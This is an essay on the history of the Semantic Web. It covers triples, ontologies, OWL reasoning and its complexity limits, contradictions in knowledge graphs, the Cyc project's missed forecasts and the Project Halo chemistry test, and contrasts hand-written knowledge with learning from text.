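# Why the hand-built Semantic Web lost to statistical methods, and what forecasters missed

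## What the Semantic Web promised, and the rival approach

The Semantic Web was a plan to add formal descriptions of content to web pages, alongside the text that people read, so that software could reason over those descriptions and act on them. *The Semantic Web* (2001), by Tim Berners-Lee, James Hendler and Ora Lassila, introduced many readers to the idea in *Scientific American*. Berners-Lee had invented the Web and directed the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets its technical standards. Hendler was responsible for research on software agents at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Lassila, of Nokia, had helped write one of the first standards that the plan relied on. Programs that learn from ordinary text now do much of what the three envisioned, mostly without formal descriptions.

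The article opens with a story. Lucy learns at the doctor's office that her mother needs to see a specialist and then have a series of physical therapy sessions. She leaves the booking to her agent, a program that pursues a user's goal without constant supervision. The agent gets details of the prescribed treatment from the doctor's agent. It then looks for providers that are covered by the mother's insurance, within 20 miles of her home, and rated excellent or very good, and compares their free appointments with the schedules of Lucy and her brother Pete, who will share the driving. Pete dislikes the first plan because he would have to drive back from a hospital across town in rush hour, so his own agent repeats the search with stricter limits. It finds a much closer clinic, but warns that Pete must move a few minor appointments and that the insurer doesn't list the clinic under physical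 therapists, though the agent has confirmed its status by other means. Pete later has his agent explain how it found the clinic.

An illustration in the article breaks the booking into seven steps. The right-hand column below adds what each step takes for granted.

| Step | What somebody must already have supplied |
|---|---|
| 1. Lucy gives her agent instructions | A vocabulary for the request: treatment, distance, rating, insurance plan |
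| 2. The agent follows links to files that define the key terms | The definitions |
| 3. It collects the treatment from the doctor's computer and the schedules from Lucy's and Pete's, then goes to a service that finds providers | A machine-readable prescription, two diaries, permission to read them, and a description of what the service does |
| 4. The agent and the service agree on payment | Shared terms for prices and payment |
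| 5. The service sends its own agents to insurers' lists and providers' sites | Lists and sites whose terms match, or have a known translation |
| 6. Lucy's agent looks for a suitable opening at individual providers and tentatively reserves it | Each clinic's hours, free appointments and booking format |
| 7. The agent sends the plan to Lucy and Pete for approval | Nothing new |

Steps 3, 5 and 6 depend on doctors, insurers and clinics that Lucy does not control. No matter how good her agent is, it can still fail if they have published nothing it can read.

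### Triples, ontologies, reasoners and annotated pages

A triple states one fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Hartman, works at, Clinic A). RDF, the Resource Description Framework, is the web standard for writing facts this way. It uses web-style identifiers instead of plain words because words are ambiguous. Berners-Lee and colleagues give the example of a business that hires clowns to deliver balloons to its customers. The business supplies its list of billing addresses, many of which are post office boxes, and the clowns end up entertaining postal workers. A program can tell mailing addresses from street addresses if the two have different identifiers.

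Two databases may use different identifiers for the same thing, and the plan relied on ontologies to handle this. An ontology is a formal list of the kinds of things in a domain, their relations and the rules that hold among them. It can record that one database's "zip code" is equivalent to another's "postal code". It can arrange kinds in a hierarchy, so that whatever is true of all locations is also true of addresses. It can also contain rules. In the article's example, if a city code belongs to a state code, and an address uses that city code, then the address has that state code. The standard language for writing ontologies is OWL, the Web Ontology Language.

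A reasoner is a program that applies an ontology to a set of triples and derives what follows. Suppose the clinic publishes (Clinic A's address, has city code, Ithaca) and another site publishes (Ithaca, has state code, New York). The reasoner can then use the rule to derive (Clinic A's address, has state code, New York), which neither site published. Every derived fact rests on specific premises and rules, which one program can send to another as a proof to check. In principle, this makes Pete's request for an explanation easy to meet.

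An annotated page is a web page with added machine-readable descriptions, which browsers usually do not display. Hendler's home page was an early example. Visitors could read a biographical note, while a program could follow a link to an ontology of computer science departments and find a statement that Hendler's doctorate came from Brown University. In the story, the annotations on the clinic's page record that Dr. Hartman works there on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays and that the booking script takes dates in the form yyyy-mm-dd. The clinic's office manager, who never took a computing course, added these annotations with off-the-shelf software.

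The plan depended mostly on that office manager, who is easy to overlook. "The Semantic Web" predicted that agents would understand the page "without needing artificial intelligence on the scale of 2001's Hal", because a person had already worked out its meaning for them. Machines would comprehend formal documents and data, "not human speech and writings", though the paper also expected some agents to use AI techniques to assemble long chains of services on demand.

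### Learning from examples

Human speech and writing are where the rival approach begins. Its practitioners do not write down what words mean. They choose a type of model with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a program sets those numbers from examples. In the simplest language models the parameters come from counting. The estimated probability that "therapy" follows "physical" is

P(therapy | physical) = count("physical therapy") / count("physical")

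If "physical" occurs 1,000 times in a collection of text and "therapy" comes next in 120 of them, the estimated probability that "therapy" follows "physical" is 0.12. A model built from such counts captures very little, but it needs no annotation, because it uses text that people wrote for other purposes. The large language models of the 2020s replace the table of counts with a neural network that has billions of parameters, but they still learn chiefly by predicting words in existing text.

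Eight years after the *Scientific American* article, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, three researchers at Google, compared the two approaches directly in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). They observed that giving text a formal label doesn't establish what the text refers to. Under the heading "Company Name", "HP" might mean Hewlett-Packard or the drilling firm Helmerich & Payne, and hundreds of businesses are called "Joe's Pizza". No ontology will list them all, so a program still has to work out from context which business is meant.

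They also proposed to solve the zip code problem, deciding when two labels mean the same thing, without an ontology. A team that included Halevy had already extracted 2.5 million distinct sets of column headings from 150 million tables on the web. If two headings rarely occur in the same table but regularly occur beside the same other headings, they may well be synonyms, and more so if the values underneath them overlap. A program can use the tables to propose equivalences for millions of headings, but some of its proposals will be wrong, whereas a reasoner can rely completely on the equivalences that people write by hand in an ontology. Halevy and colleagues accepted the errors as long as the inferences were good enough to connect data that would otherwise stay separate.

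The Semantic Web and its rival differ mainly in how they acquire knowledge. Anyone building either kind of system has to choose a language for representing knowledge, get knowledge into that language, and draw inferences from it, and there are several ways to do each. A program can learn logical relations from text, for example, so it would be a mistake to reduce the dispute to logic against counting, as the three warned.

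### The goal and the method

The 2001 article therefore made two predictions, one about a goal and one about a method. Software would act on information from the web on people's behalf, and it would depend on people writing down the meaning of that information in formal languages. Either prediction could come true without the other. A forecaster who said in 2005 that programs would one day book appointments from clinics' websites was right about the goal, regardless of their views on annotation. A sceptic who said the Semantic Web would fail could be right about the method and still be badly wrong about what software would come to do.

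*From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025) traces the same split through three generations of web agents. In the 1990s, designers built coordination into the platform that agents ran on. The Semantic Web moved that work into annotated data. Agents based on language models rely on the model to interpret ordinary language, including descriptions of the tools they can call.

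How much the goal includes is open to dispute. *Unrethinking the Semantic Web*, a 2026 paper by Lassila and Hendler, two of the original three authors, and Aidan Hogan, a computer scientist at the University of Chile, argues that a true agent needs access to its user's personal data under policies the user controls, must deal with other people's agents, and must be able to verify and explain its work. The three do not think current agents meet that standard. They now consider building agents from symbols alone more optimistic than it once seemed, but they also think it too optimistic to trust purely neural agents with, say, key healthcare decisions, and they favour a combination. They have a point, since the story of Pete and Lucy includes both permissions and explanations. But most of the story consists of searching, comparing and booking, and the objection has much less force for those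 tasks.

### From RDF to agents that use the web

Semantic Web research went through three overlapping phases. Ontologies dominated the early and mid-2000s, but they proved expensive to build and hard to reuse. From 2006 researchers turned to linked data, meaning published sets of triples that refer to one another's identifiers, usually with little or no ontology. Combining these sets took more work than enthusiasts had hoped. From 2012 the focus moved to knowledge graphs, which are large stores of entities and relations, usually controlled by one organisation. Linked data dropped most of the logic in the 2001 plan, and the typical company knowledge graph dropped the plan's openness and decentralisation.

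| Year | Event | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | First draft of RDF | Early standards |
| 2001 | *Scientific American* article | Ontologies |
| 2004 | OWL becomes a W3C standard | Ontologies |
| 2006 | Linked data principles | Linked data |
| 2011 | Search companies launch schema.org, a simple shared vocabulary for annotating pages | Linked data |
| 2012 | Google launches its Knowledge Graph | Knowledge graphs |
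| 2017 | Researchers introduce the transformer, the network design behind large language models | Language models |
| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Language models |
| 2023 | AutoGPT, an early agent built on a language model, navigates the web and plans tasks | Web-using agents |
| 2024–2025 | Anthropic and Google publish protocols that connect agents to tools and to one another | Web-using agents |
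| 2026 | Agents operate websites, and payment networks such as Visa and Mastercard have protocols for them | Web-using agents |

The last five rows belong to the rival approach. Knowledge graphs remained in use after language models arrived, and many systems now use both.

The Semantic Web lost in the sense that its method did not deliver the goal. The best evidence comes from its own advocates, who had every reason to report success. Five years after the article, *The Semantic Web Revisited* (Shadbolt, Berners-Lee and Hall, 2006) conceded that the idea "remains largely unrealized". In 2026 Hogan and colleagues still placed the web of Pete and Lucy "just out of reach". Their paper also lists a great deal that people use every day: most websites now embed some metadata in a format that descends from RDF, biomedicine runs on hundreds of ontologies that work together, and Wikidata, the open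 knowledge graph that supplies Wikipedia, describes more than 100 million entities. They quote with approval a description of the Semantic Web as a "catastrophically successful failure", and add "so far".

### A forgotten wave of AI

Histories of artificial intelligence tend to leave all this out. In *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025) put 16 published illustrations of the field's "summers" and "winters", its periods of enthusiasm and disappointment, on one scale from −10 to +10. In the combined picture, 1995 to 2010 is a winter, and none of the 16 shows the Semantic Web or software agents as a boom. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen argue that the period contained a large wave of AI research that later writers forgot.

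Part of their explanation is about labels. They cite Lassila's suggestion that "artificial intelligence" had such a poor reputation around 2001 that researchers preferred terms like "knowledge representation" and "software agents". The standard classification of computing research still lists the Semantic Web under information systems rather than AI. The community has since come to avoid its own name too. According to Hogan and colleagues, the International Semantic Web Conference last published a main research paper with "Semantic Web" in the title in 2016.

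Pitkäranta and Hyvönen's evidence for the size of the wave varies in quality. A Google Scholar search in March 2025 returned 3.41 million results for "Semantic Web", 5.47 million for "machine learning" and 7.25 million for "artificial intelligence". They call such counts indicative only, but the counts may be less reliable than that. The same table lists 5.94 million results for "software agents", while their separate counts for that term by five-year period, from 1970 to 2024, add up to about 85,000. The larger figure is seventy times higher, probably because that search did not require the two words to appear together. The trend over time is better supported. In Google's collection of English-language books, use of "Semantic Web" rose steeply after 2001 and peaked between 2005 and 2010. Petrova and colleagues used a different database and corrected for the growth of computer science. They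 found that "semantic web service" peaked in 2008, at about 143 of every 100,000 publications in the field, while "Agentic AI" reached 273 per 100,000 in 2025 and 807 in the first five months of 2026.

The Semantic Web boom was large by the standards of its time. Whether to call it AI is partly a matter of taste, but the usual charts of past booms leave it out. A forecaster who relies on them will miss a case in which prominent researchers, a standards body and public funders all backed a method that fell short of its goal.

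Accounts differ on why it fell short. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen stress the technology, saying that the field relied on logic and that its agents lacked the language processing later systems learned from data. Petrova and colleagues also point to weak agents but call the main obstacle a failure of incentives, because annotation was expensive and no business model paid for it. If incentives were the whole trouble, cheap annotation would have rescued the plan, but agents that were too weak would still have been unable to cope with the errors and contradictions of a fully annotated web.

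## How software reasons over an ontology, and where it breaks

In principle, a reasoner could have answered the central question in Lucy's search, which was whether a particular clinic was suitable for her mother. Suppose the reasoner has collected five triples from different sites.

- (Plan P, covers, Lucy's mother)
- (Hartman, accepts, Plan P)
- (Hartman, is a, physical therapist)
- (Clinic A, employs, Hartman)
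- (Clinic A, is a, clinic)

None of these is about eligibility. To reach a conclusion about eligibility, the reasoner needs axioms, the general statements that make up the logical part of an ontology. OWL's axioms are written in description logic, a family of logics for describing classes of things and the relations between them. In the table, ⊑ means "every ... is a ...", ⊓ means "and", and ∃ means "at least one".

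| Axiom in English | Axiom in description logic |
|---|---|
| Anything that covers Lucy's mother is a suitable plan | ∃covers.{Lucy's mother} ⊑ SuitablePlan |
| Every physical therapist who accepts a suitable plan is a suitable therapist | PhysicalTherapist ⊓ ∃accepts.SuitablePlan ⊑ SuitableTherapist |
| Every clinic that employs a suitable therapist is an eligible clinic | Clinic ⊓ ∃employs.SuitableTherapist ⊑ EligibleClinic |

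The derivation takes three steps. Plan P covers Lucy's mother, so it is a suitable plan. Hartman is a physical therapist and accepts Plan P, so Hartman is a suitable therapist. Clinic A is a clinic and employs Hartman, so it is an eligible clinic.

### Testing a claim by looking for a contradiction

Working forwards from the facts is enough here because each axiom has only one possible outcome. OWL also allows "or" and "not", which can leave several possibilities open. Most OWL reasoners of the 2000s handled this with the tableau method. To test whether a claim follows, the reasoner assumes that the claim is false and tries to describe a situation in which that assumption, the triples and the axioms all hold. The claim follows if every attempt ends in a contradiction, but a successful attempt gives a counterexample.

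In this case the reasoner assumes that Clinic A is not an eligible clinic. It then treats each axiom as a choice, since "every C is a D" means that each thing either is not a C or is a D.

| Axiom applied to | Options that fail at once | Option left, and what follows |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | It is an eligible clinic (contradicts the assumption); it is not a clinic (contradicts a triple) | It employs no suitable therapist, so Hartman is not one |
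| Hartman | Hartman is a suitable therapist (contradicts the row above); Hartman is not a physical therapist (contradicts a triple) | Hartman accepts no suitable plan, so Plan P is not one |
| Plan P | It is a suitable plan (contradicts the row above); it does not cover Lucy's mother (contradicts a triple) | None |

Every option fails, so Clinic A must be an eligible clinic.

On larger problems this search can grow very quickly. In *Hypertableau Reasoning for Description Logics*, Motik, Shearer and Horrocks (2014) give an example in which a tableau reasoner that guesses in an unlucky order must redo every later guess whenever it changes an earlier one. Twenty yes-or-no guesses already allow about a million combinations. Yet the axiom in their example needs no guessing, because it is equivalent to an if-then rule that a program can apply forwards. Their reasoner, HermiT, avoids such needless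 guesses.

Axioms can also force a reasoner to add unnamed individuals. If every therapist has two supervisors who are themselves therapists, the reasoner must add two supervisors for Hartman, then four more, then eight. It must detect that the pattern repeats, or it will never finish. In Motik and colleagues' tests, these growing structures appeared to slow reasoners down more than the guessing did.

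### Missing facts and duplicate names

Without the triple (Hartman, accepts, Plan P), the reasoner can no longer derive that Clinic A is eligible, because the remaining statements are consistent with Hartman accepting no suitable plan. It cannot derive that the clinic is ineligible either, because OWL follows the open-world assumption, under which failing to prove a statement is not evidence that the statement is false. An airline's passenger list follows the opposite, closed-world assumption, under which anyone not on the list is taken not to be on the flight.

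The open-world assumption suits the web, where no site holds every fact, but it works poorly for booking appointments. An appointment is free when nobody has taken it, but a reasoner cannot infer that from the absence of a booking. The clinic would have to publish every free slot or declare in an axiom that its diary is complete. Omissions are also hard to catch. If an axiom says that every clinic employs at least one therapist and a clinic lists none, a reasoner reports no error and infers that the clinic employs a therapist whose identity is unknown.

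In 2017 the W3C standardised a language for catching such omissions, the Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL). A shape is a set of constraints that certain items must meet, for example that every clinic lists at least one therapist. Scherp, Groener and colleagues (2024) explain in *Semantic Web* that SHACL checks triples under the closed-world assumption and treats different names as different things. A clinic with no listed therapist therefore fails the check and appears in a report. *A Review of SHACL* (2021) notes that such checks are particularly necessary for RDF because it imposes no schema of its own.

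SHACL works well for an organisation that can correct its own data. It is less useful to Lucy's agent, which can discover that a triple is missing but cannot make the clinic supply it. SHACL also needs shapes, which are impractical to write by hand for the largest graphs. Scherp and colleagues describe software that extracts shapes from about two billion Wikidata facts in under an hour and a half and discards patterns that are too rare or unreliable. The software derives these constraints by counting, much as Halevy and colleagues found synonyms in web tables.

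Suppose the insurer does publish the missing fact, but under its own identifier: (Provider 4471, accepts, Plan P). The derivation still fails because no triple states that Hartman and Provider 4471 are the same person, although the reasoner doesn't assume they are different. Adding (Hartman, same as, Provider 4471) fixes it. OWL has a standard relation for such links, but deciding when to use it is difficult. Scherp and colleagues cite the German National Library, which linked its author records to other datasets by hand and had to distinguish the former chancellor Helmut Kohl from another author of the same name. Such links also multiply the reasoner's work. One service returned more than 100 identifiers for the band ABBA, and a reasoner that applied them all would turn each triple about the band into more than a hundred.

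The same flexibility about names can hide mistakes. If an axiom allows each therapist only one employer, and another site publishes (Clinic B, employs, Hartman), the reasoner infers that Clinic A and Clinic B are the same clinic instead of reporting an error. Lucy's mother may then go to the wrong address.

### One false triple

We can add to the original five triples an axiom that nothing is both a clinic and a physical therapist. This causes no trouble until a business directory publishes (Hartman, is a, clinic) because its form has no better category. The triples and axioms can then no longer all be true, and logicians call such a set inconsistent.

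In classical logic, every claim follows from an inconsistent set of statements. A claim follows from a set if it is true in every situation where all the set's statements are true. An inconsistent set has no such situation, so every claim meets that condition. The tableau method gives the same result because the reasoner finds the existing contradiction whatever claim it tests. It can derive that Clinic A is eligible, that Clinic A is not eligible, and that Lucy's mother is an insurance plan. As Nentidis, Akasiadis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dealing with Inconsistency for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, even an insignificant contradiction undermines unrelated conclusions.

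Contradictions were common on the web. Hogan (2020), in *The Semantic Web: Two Decades On*, recalls a crawl of 4 million RDF documents that found 301,000 inconsistencies, about one for every 13 documents. About 294,000 involved datatypes, such as text where an ontology requires a number. Another 7,000 or so involved things assigned to two classes that an ontology had declared disjoint, meaning that nothing can belong to both. Sometimes the ontology is wrong rather than the triple. An ontology might reasonably state that all mayors are people, but Hogan notes that Sunol, California once elected a dog called Bosco as mayor.

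Wikidata shows how a relatively small number of mistakes can produce a very large number of conflicts. *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* (Doğan and Patel-Schneider, 2024) reports about 10 million cases, as of August 2024, of an item or class falling under two supposedly disjoint classes. It traces them to 14,480 root cases, more than 10,000 of which arose because editors had used "gene" for both a sequence of bases, which is abstract information, and the physical molecule. A classical reasoner that treated these disjointness statements as axioms could do nothing useful with the data. Wikidata stays usable because it stores them as ordinary statements and draws no inferences from them. Separate programs report the violations, and volunteers decide what to fix.

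Researchers have also designed reasoners that tolerate contradictions. The conflict over Hartman involves only three statements: that Hartman is a physical therapist, that Hartman is a clinic, and that nothing is both. Removing any one of them restores consistency, but logic alone does not determine which one is wrong. A repair is a version of the data made consistent by removing as little as possible. If we assume the axioms are correct, there are two repairs. Clinic A is eligible in the one that keeps Hartman as a physical therapist, but not in the one that keeps Hartman as a clinic.

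A cautious reasoner accepts only what follows in every repair. It still derives that Plan P is suitable, which is an improvement on classical logic, but it loses the correct answer about Clinic A. A bold reasoner accepts whatever follows in at least one repair, so it finds the clinic but also accepts that Hartman is a clinic. Cautious reasoning can also be slow. According to *Querying Inconsistent Prioritized Data with ORBITS* (2022), it is coNP-hard in the size of the data even in the simplest settings, which means no known method is fast in every case.

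Provenance, a record of where each triple came from, can help a system choose between the repairs. PROV-O, a 2013 W3C standard, provides a vocabulary for recording which people or programs produced a piece of data and how. If a licensing board published that Hartman is a physical therapist, and a system ranks the board above the business directory, it can ignore the repair that discards the board's triple. Even a cautious reasoner then concludes that Clinic A is eligible. This works as long as somebody records the sources and ranks them sensibly, but Scherp and colleagues find that users of the Semantic Web still have few ways to judge individual facts.

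Even finding the contradictions in a large graph is hard, because exhaustive methods do not scale. Nentidis and colleagues describe several approximate methods. One, by Heiko Paulheim and Heiner Stuckenschmidt, is a classifier that learns from examples to predict whether a set of triples is consistent with an ontology. Its accuracy was as high as 96% on some datasets. That is good enough to help a human editor decide what to check, but it gives up the certainty that was the main attraction of logic.

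### Worst cases and medical ontologies

Even with perfect data, reasoning can take far too long. Complexity theory describes how the worst-case work grows with the size of the input. The table gives the standard results for checking whether an ontology and its triples are consistent.

| Language | What it allows | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| OWL DL | "And", "or", "not", counting, named individuals | NExpTime-complete |
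| OWL 2 DL | The same, plus chains of relations (a father's brother is an uncle) | N2ExpTime-complete |
| OWL 2 EL | Large class hierarchies, without "or" or general "not" | Polynomial |
| OWL 2 QL | Simple ontologies over large databases | Polynomial |
| OWL 2 RL | Axioms that work as if-then rules | Polynomial |

Stephan Tobies proved the OWL DL result in 2000 for SHOIQ, which Motik and colleagues describe as the logic underlying OWL. Yevgeny Kazakov proved the OWL 2 DL result in 2008. The last three rows are profiles, which are restricted versions of OWL 2 that give up some expressive power for speed. Their bounds appear in the W3C's specification. *Supporting Risk Management for Medical Devices via the Riskman Ontology and Shapes* (2024) relies on the polynomial bound for EL and uses shapes to check the data. The clinic's axioms also fit within EL.

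NExpTime-complete problems can take exponential time, roughly 2^n steps for an input of size n, even on an imaginary computer that always guesses correctly. N2ExpTime-complete problems can take roughly 2^(2^n) steps on the same computer. When n is 10, the first number is about a thousand and the second has 309 digits.

These bounds are a poor guide to how reasoners perform on real ontologies. Around 2009 Motik and colleagues tested HermiT and two established reasoners on 392 ontologies, many of them biological or medical, using a laptop with 2 GB of memory. They timed how long each reasoner took to work out which classes fall under which others. The three differed very little on most ontologies. HermiT's worst case is worse than the theory requires, yet it was the only one to finish several of the harder ontologies.

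The kind of axiom affected reasoning time more than the number of classes did. HermiT took 132 seconds to process a gazetteer with about 151,000 classes, but 344 seconds for a teaching example about wine with 138. The wine ontology uses named individuals in its definitions, which prevented HermiT from reusing earlier work. HermiT did fail on SNOMED CT, a very large medical terminology, because of its size, but reasoners with a specialised method for EL handled it easily. Neither HermiT nor the best tableau reasoners of the time could process the full version of GALEN, another medical ontology.

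SNOMED CT is easy to reason over by design. Numerous countries require its use for coding health records, and *OntoVerbal* (2013) notes that it stays within the EL profile and leaves out disjointness. Without disjointness or negation, it can't contradict itself. Its editors can choose which kinds of axiom to allow, run a reasoner before each release, and rewrite whatever causes trouble. A ten-minute run would be acceptable because no user is waiting for the result. Other biomedical projects made a similar choice, and *Neuro-symbolic representation learning on biological knowledge graphs* (2016) reports that EL is widely used for the field's large ontologies and is sufficient for many tasks.

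On the open web nobody has that kind of control. If an agent combines ontologies from an insurer, a clinic and a map service, any one of those sites can add an axiom that pushes the combination outside every tractable profile. The agent could ignore whatever doesn't fit, but it would miss some conclusions. Complexity was therefore a real difficulty, though probably not the fatal one. Tractable profiles largely dealt with it, but they can't supply missing triples or correct false ones.

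### Truth without conditions

Achille Zappa, a researcher at Soka University in Japan, thinks the trouble goes deeper than slow or fragile reasoners. Zappa (2026) argues in *Semantic Knowledge Technologies* that the standards "formalised truth and left out conditions and competence". The clinic example contains all three omissions that Zappa names.

The triple (Hartman, accepts, Plan P) includes no conditions, though it may have been true only last year or only for patients with a referral. If another site reports that Hartman does not accept Plan P, a reasoner cannot distinguish a contradiction from a change of policy. Zappa's own example comes from biology, where two databases may record different sugars attached to the same position on a protein. The records conflict if the tissue and experimental conditions were the same, and otherwise both may be correct, but the triples alone don't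 show which is the case.

The standards also leave out operations. RDF and OWL connect terms only to other terms, and they don't record whether a program can check, convert or reserve the thing a term describes. A reasoner can therefore derive that Clinic A is eligible but have no way to book an appointment there.

The last thing Zappa leaves out is coverage, meaning which questions a store of triples can answer competently. Publishers have no standard way to declare this. If the insurer's site lists no therapists in Lucy's town, her agent cannot tell whether there are none or the insurer has not entered them yet. Under the open-world assumption, a missing entry does not imply that there are no therapists there, so the insurer has to declare whether its list is complete.

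Zappa contrasts this with the more common view that the failure was social, caused by poor incentives, which Petrova and colleagues stress, and by communities that did not agree on ontologies. Zappa accepts that these problems were real but thinks they explain slow adoption rather than missing capability. This distinction is useful because social obstacles account for the millions of pages that were never annotated. They do much less to explain why agents like Lucy's did not appear in biomedicine, where people were willing to do the work and built large ontologies that reasoners could handle. Missing conditions and operations are a plausible reason, although the agents of the time had other weaknesses.

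Zappa overstates the case in one respect, because every omission had a partial remedy. PROV-O could record where a claim came from, and the nanopublication format, proposed in 2010, packaged each claim with its source. OWL-S, a vocabulary for web services, described operations in detail, and other vocabularies described what a dataset contained. Zappa lists all of these as forerunners and acknowledges that OWL-S was not adopted. The failure of OWL-S looks at least partly social, since a clinic that gained nothing from publishing its opening hours had even less reason to publish a formal description of its booking system.

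The two explanations reinforce each other. Bare triples were easy enough for some people to write, but they left out information an agent needed. Fuller descriptions would have taken more work, when too few people were willing to write even the bare ones. Ordinary prose often includes the missing conditions. A clinic's web page may well mention that Hartman takes Plan P only with a referral, because patients need to know, and a program that learns from text has at least a chance of picking that up.

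As a remedy, Zappa proposes a store of claims that records their conditions, sources and available operations, and declares what it covers. Most of it does not exist yet. Zappa says a system without such a store would refute the argument if it reliably checked claims, traced its conclusions to their premises, acted on what it holds and refused questions beyond its knowledge. By Zappa's account, the old obstacle was the effort of writing claims in so much detail, which software that extracts them from text has now reduced.

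## What it cost to write knowledge by hand

Turning knowledge into formal statements had slowed AI projects long before the Semantic Web. Expert systems, most popular in the 1980s, used if-then rules from specialists to solve narrow problems such as diagnosing an illness. Getting those rules from the specialists was so slow and expensive that researchers called it the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

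Suppose a clinic wants a program that assigns patients to physical therapists. A knowledge engineer, someone trained to write formal rules, interviews the head therapist, who says that patients with new hips go to Hartman. The engineer asks more questions and learns that "new" means within six months, and that patients with heart trouble go to somebody else. The engineer writes all this in a formal language, runs it on old cases and takes the failures back to the head therapist. When Hartman leaves, somebody must find and change every rule that mentions Hartman.

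New rules can also interact with old ones. A researcher working on software to understand English encoded "X fell" as "gravity carried X downward". Under another rule in the same system, anyone who fell into a river would drown if they could not swim and had no friends to help. Gravity has no arms, legs or friends, so under these rules it drowned when it carried someone into a river. Each rule looks sensible on its own, so rereading either one would not reveal the mistake. Someone adding a rule to a system of 1,000 has 1,000 possible conflicts to consider, plus those that involve several rules at once.

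### Cyc

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to remove the bottleneck with one enormous hand-coding project, Cyc, which began at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) explained in *CYC* that it would contain common sense, meaning what an encyclopedia assumes its readers already know, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. They expected each addition to make the next one easier, because an engineer who had described lions could copy the description and edit it for tigers. Once its store was large enough, they expected Cyc to find the right description to copy, make most of the edits itself and eventually read some articles on its own. If they were right, the hand-coding would have to be done only once.

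The team started with a three-sentence article on coke, the fuel. It describes coke as a hard, grey, porous material that remains when coal is heated without air and is used in extracting metals. To record these facts, they had to write entries for coke, coking and smelting, and then dozens more for the concepts and relations those entries used. The team had to redesign the relation for "hard" because coke is hard for a fuel but not compared with diamonds. They then added facts the article leaves unsaid, for example that half a lump of coke is still coke, and that nobody would make coke from coal unless coke was worth more. They were surprised by how much of common sense concerned economics and human motives.

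A one-volume encyclopedia has about 30,000 articles, most of them a paragraph long. Lenat and colleagues allowed one person-day per paragraph, which comes to about 150 person-years. In 1985 an average article still required dozens of new common-sense entries, but they guessed that after the first few thousand articles this would fall to one new entry for every ten articles.

A decade later, Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that a hundred person-years of work had produced about a million hand-written axioms, such as that people must be awake to eat. Much of the work had gone into repairs. Engineers originally gave each statement a numerical certainty. Builders of expert systems were known to adjust the fourth or fifth decimal place of such numbers so that one rule would narrowly override another. That is unmanageable when dozens of people are writing hundreds of thousands of rules. The team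 replaced the numbers with statements that one assertion is more likely than another. It also adopted a more expressive language and had to re-enter its knowledge by hand.

Lenat made several dated predictions about when Cyc would need less help.

| Date | What Lenat expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | A desk encyclopedia encoded in about ten years | By about 1990 the team had switched to the background knowledge that articles leave out |
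| 1989–1991 | About 10 million facts by 1994 or 1995, when reading would overtake hand entry; Cyc on every computer by about 2000 | About 1 million hand-written axioms in 1995 |
| 1995 | Great progress in language understanding and machine learning within ten years, built on Cyc | In 2005 Cycorp, Lenat's company, launched a game in which volunteers judged whether statements were true |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, and everything humanity knows by 2011 | About 24.5 million assertions in 2017 |
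| 2016 | Cyc largely done, apart from specialist fields | Staff still interviewed experts for new customers |

The threshold at which Cyc was supposed to start learning mainly by reading changed, as did the date. In 1991 the threshold was about ten million facts. The 1995 article put it at a million axioms, the number the team had just reached, though the 1991 figure may have included facts that Cyc inferred for itself. Reading never replaced hand entry.

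Cyc eventually held about 30 million assertions. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) estimates that the project took $200 million and 2,000 person-years in total, and concludes that it failed. The cost of an assertion fell from roughly $5 before 2010 to $0.70 after 2015, although these estimates are too low to fit the $200 million total. The cost may have fallen because Cycorp was by then adding companies' written business rules, which are easier to formalise than common sense. Even if the estimates are right, a sevenfold improvement in three decades is far less than Lenat had predicted.

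Cyc did find some paying work. It flagged a possible case of insider dealing because an organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and it had a rule that neighbours at work know each other. But the company selling Cyc said in MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) that it prepared the system for each case by interviewing experts and reading documents. The builders of expert systems had worked the same way in the 1980s.

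Lenat defended the approach until his death in 2023. That year, *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) argued that language models produce plausible answers that are not necessarily correct, while Cyc could show every step of its reasoning and the source of each fact, in real time, even in a very expressive logic. The paper proposed combining the two. In 1985 hand-written knowledge was supposed to enable programs to learn from language. By 2023 they had done so without it, and Lenat was recommending Cyc mainly as a way to make them trustworthy. In the obituary *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had long argued for such combinations, credited Lenat as the first "to try really hard to make it actually work".

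*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which also advocates explicit common sense, describes Cyc's reception outside Cycorp as lukewarm, possibly because the system was closed. That may be why few outsiders used it, but even Cycorp's own staff, who had full access, could not get it to learn by reading. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) argues that explicit common sense is still needed, because language models leave theirs implicit and each robotics project still builds its own store of everyday knowledge.

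### The chemistry exam

Cyc was hard to judge from outside because it was rarely tested in public. Project Halo publicly tested it alongside two rivals. Vulcan, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's company, wanted to build a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer questions across the sciences. For a pilot that ended in 2004 or shortly before, it hired teams from Cycorp, the software firm Ontoprise and the research institute SRI International. Each had four months to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. The pages came from the syllabus for Advanced Placement (AP), a US programme in which school pupils take college-level courses.

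The exam contained 100 new questions, half of them multiple-choice. The systems could not read English, so the teams had to translate the questions into their formal languages within two weeks, and a committee checked that the translations contained no hints. Three chemistry professors then marked the answers and the explanations separately.

Most of the professors gave the systems more than 40% for correctness, comparable to a 3 on AP's five-point scale, on which the average human candidate scored 2.82. SRI came slightly ahead of Ontoprise, with Cycorp third. On the multiple-choice questions, SRI and Ontoprise scored about 70% and Cycorp just over 50%. The systems scored lower on their explanations, and some of Cycorp's ran to more than 16 pages. All three systems failed a question about the difference between the subscript 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 written in front of the formula. They had relevant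 facts about both, but no method for comparing them.

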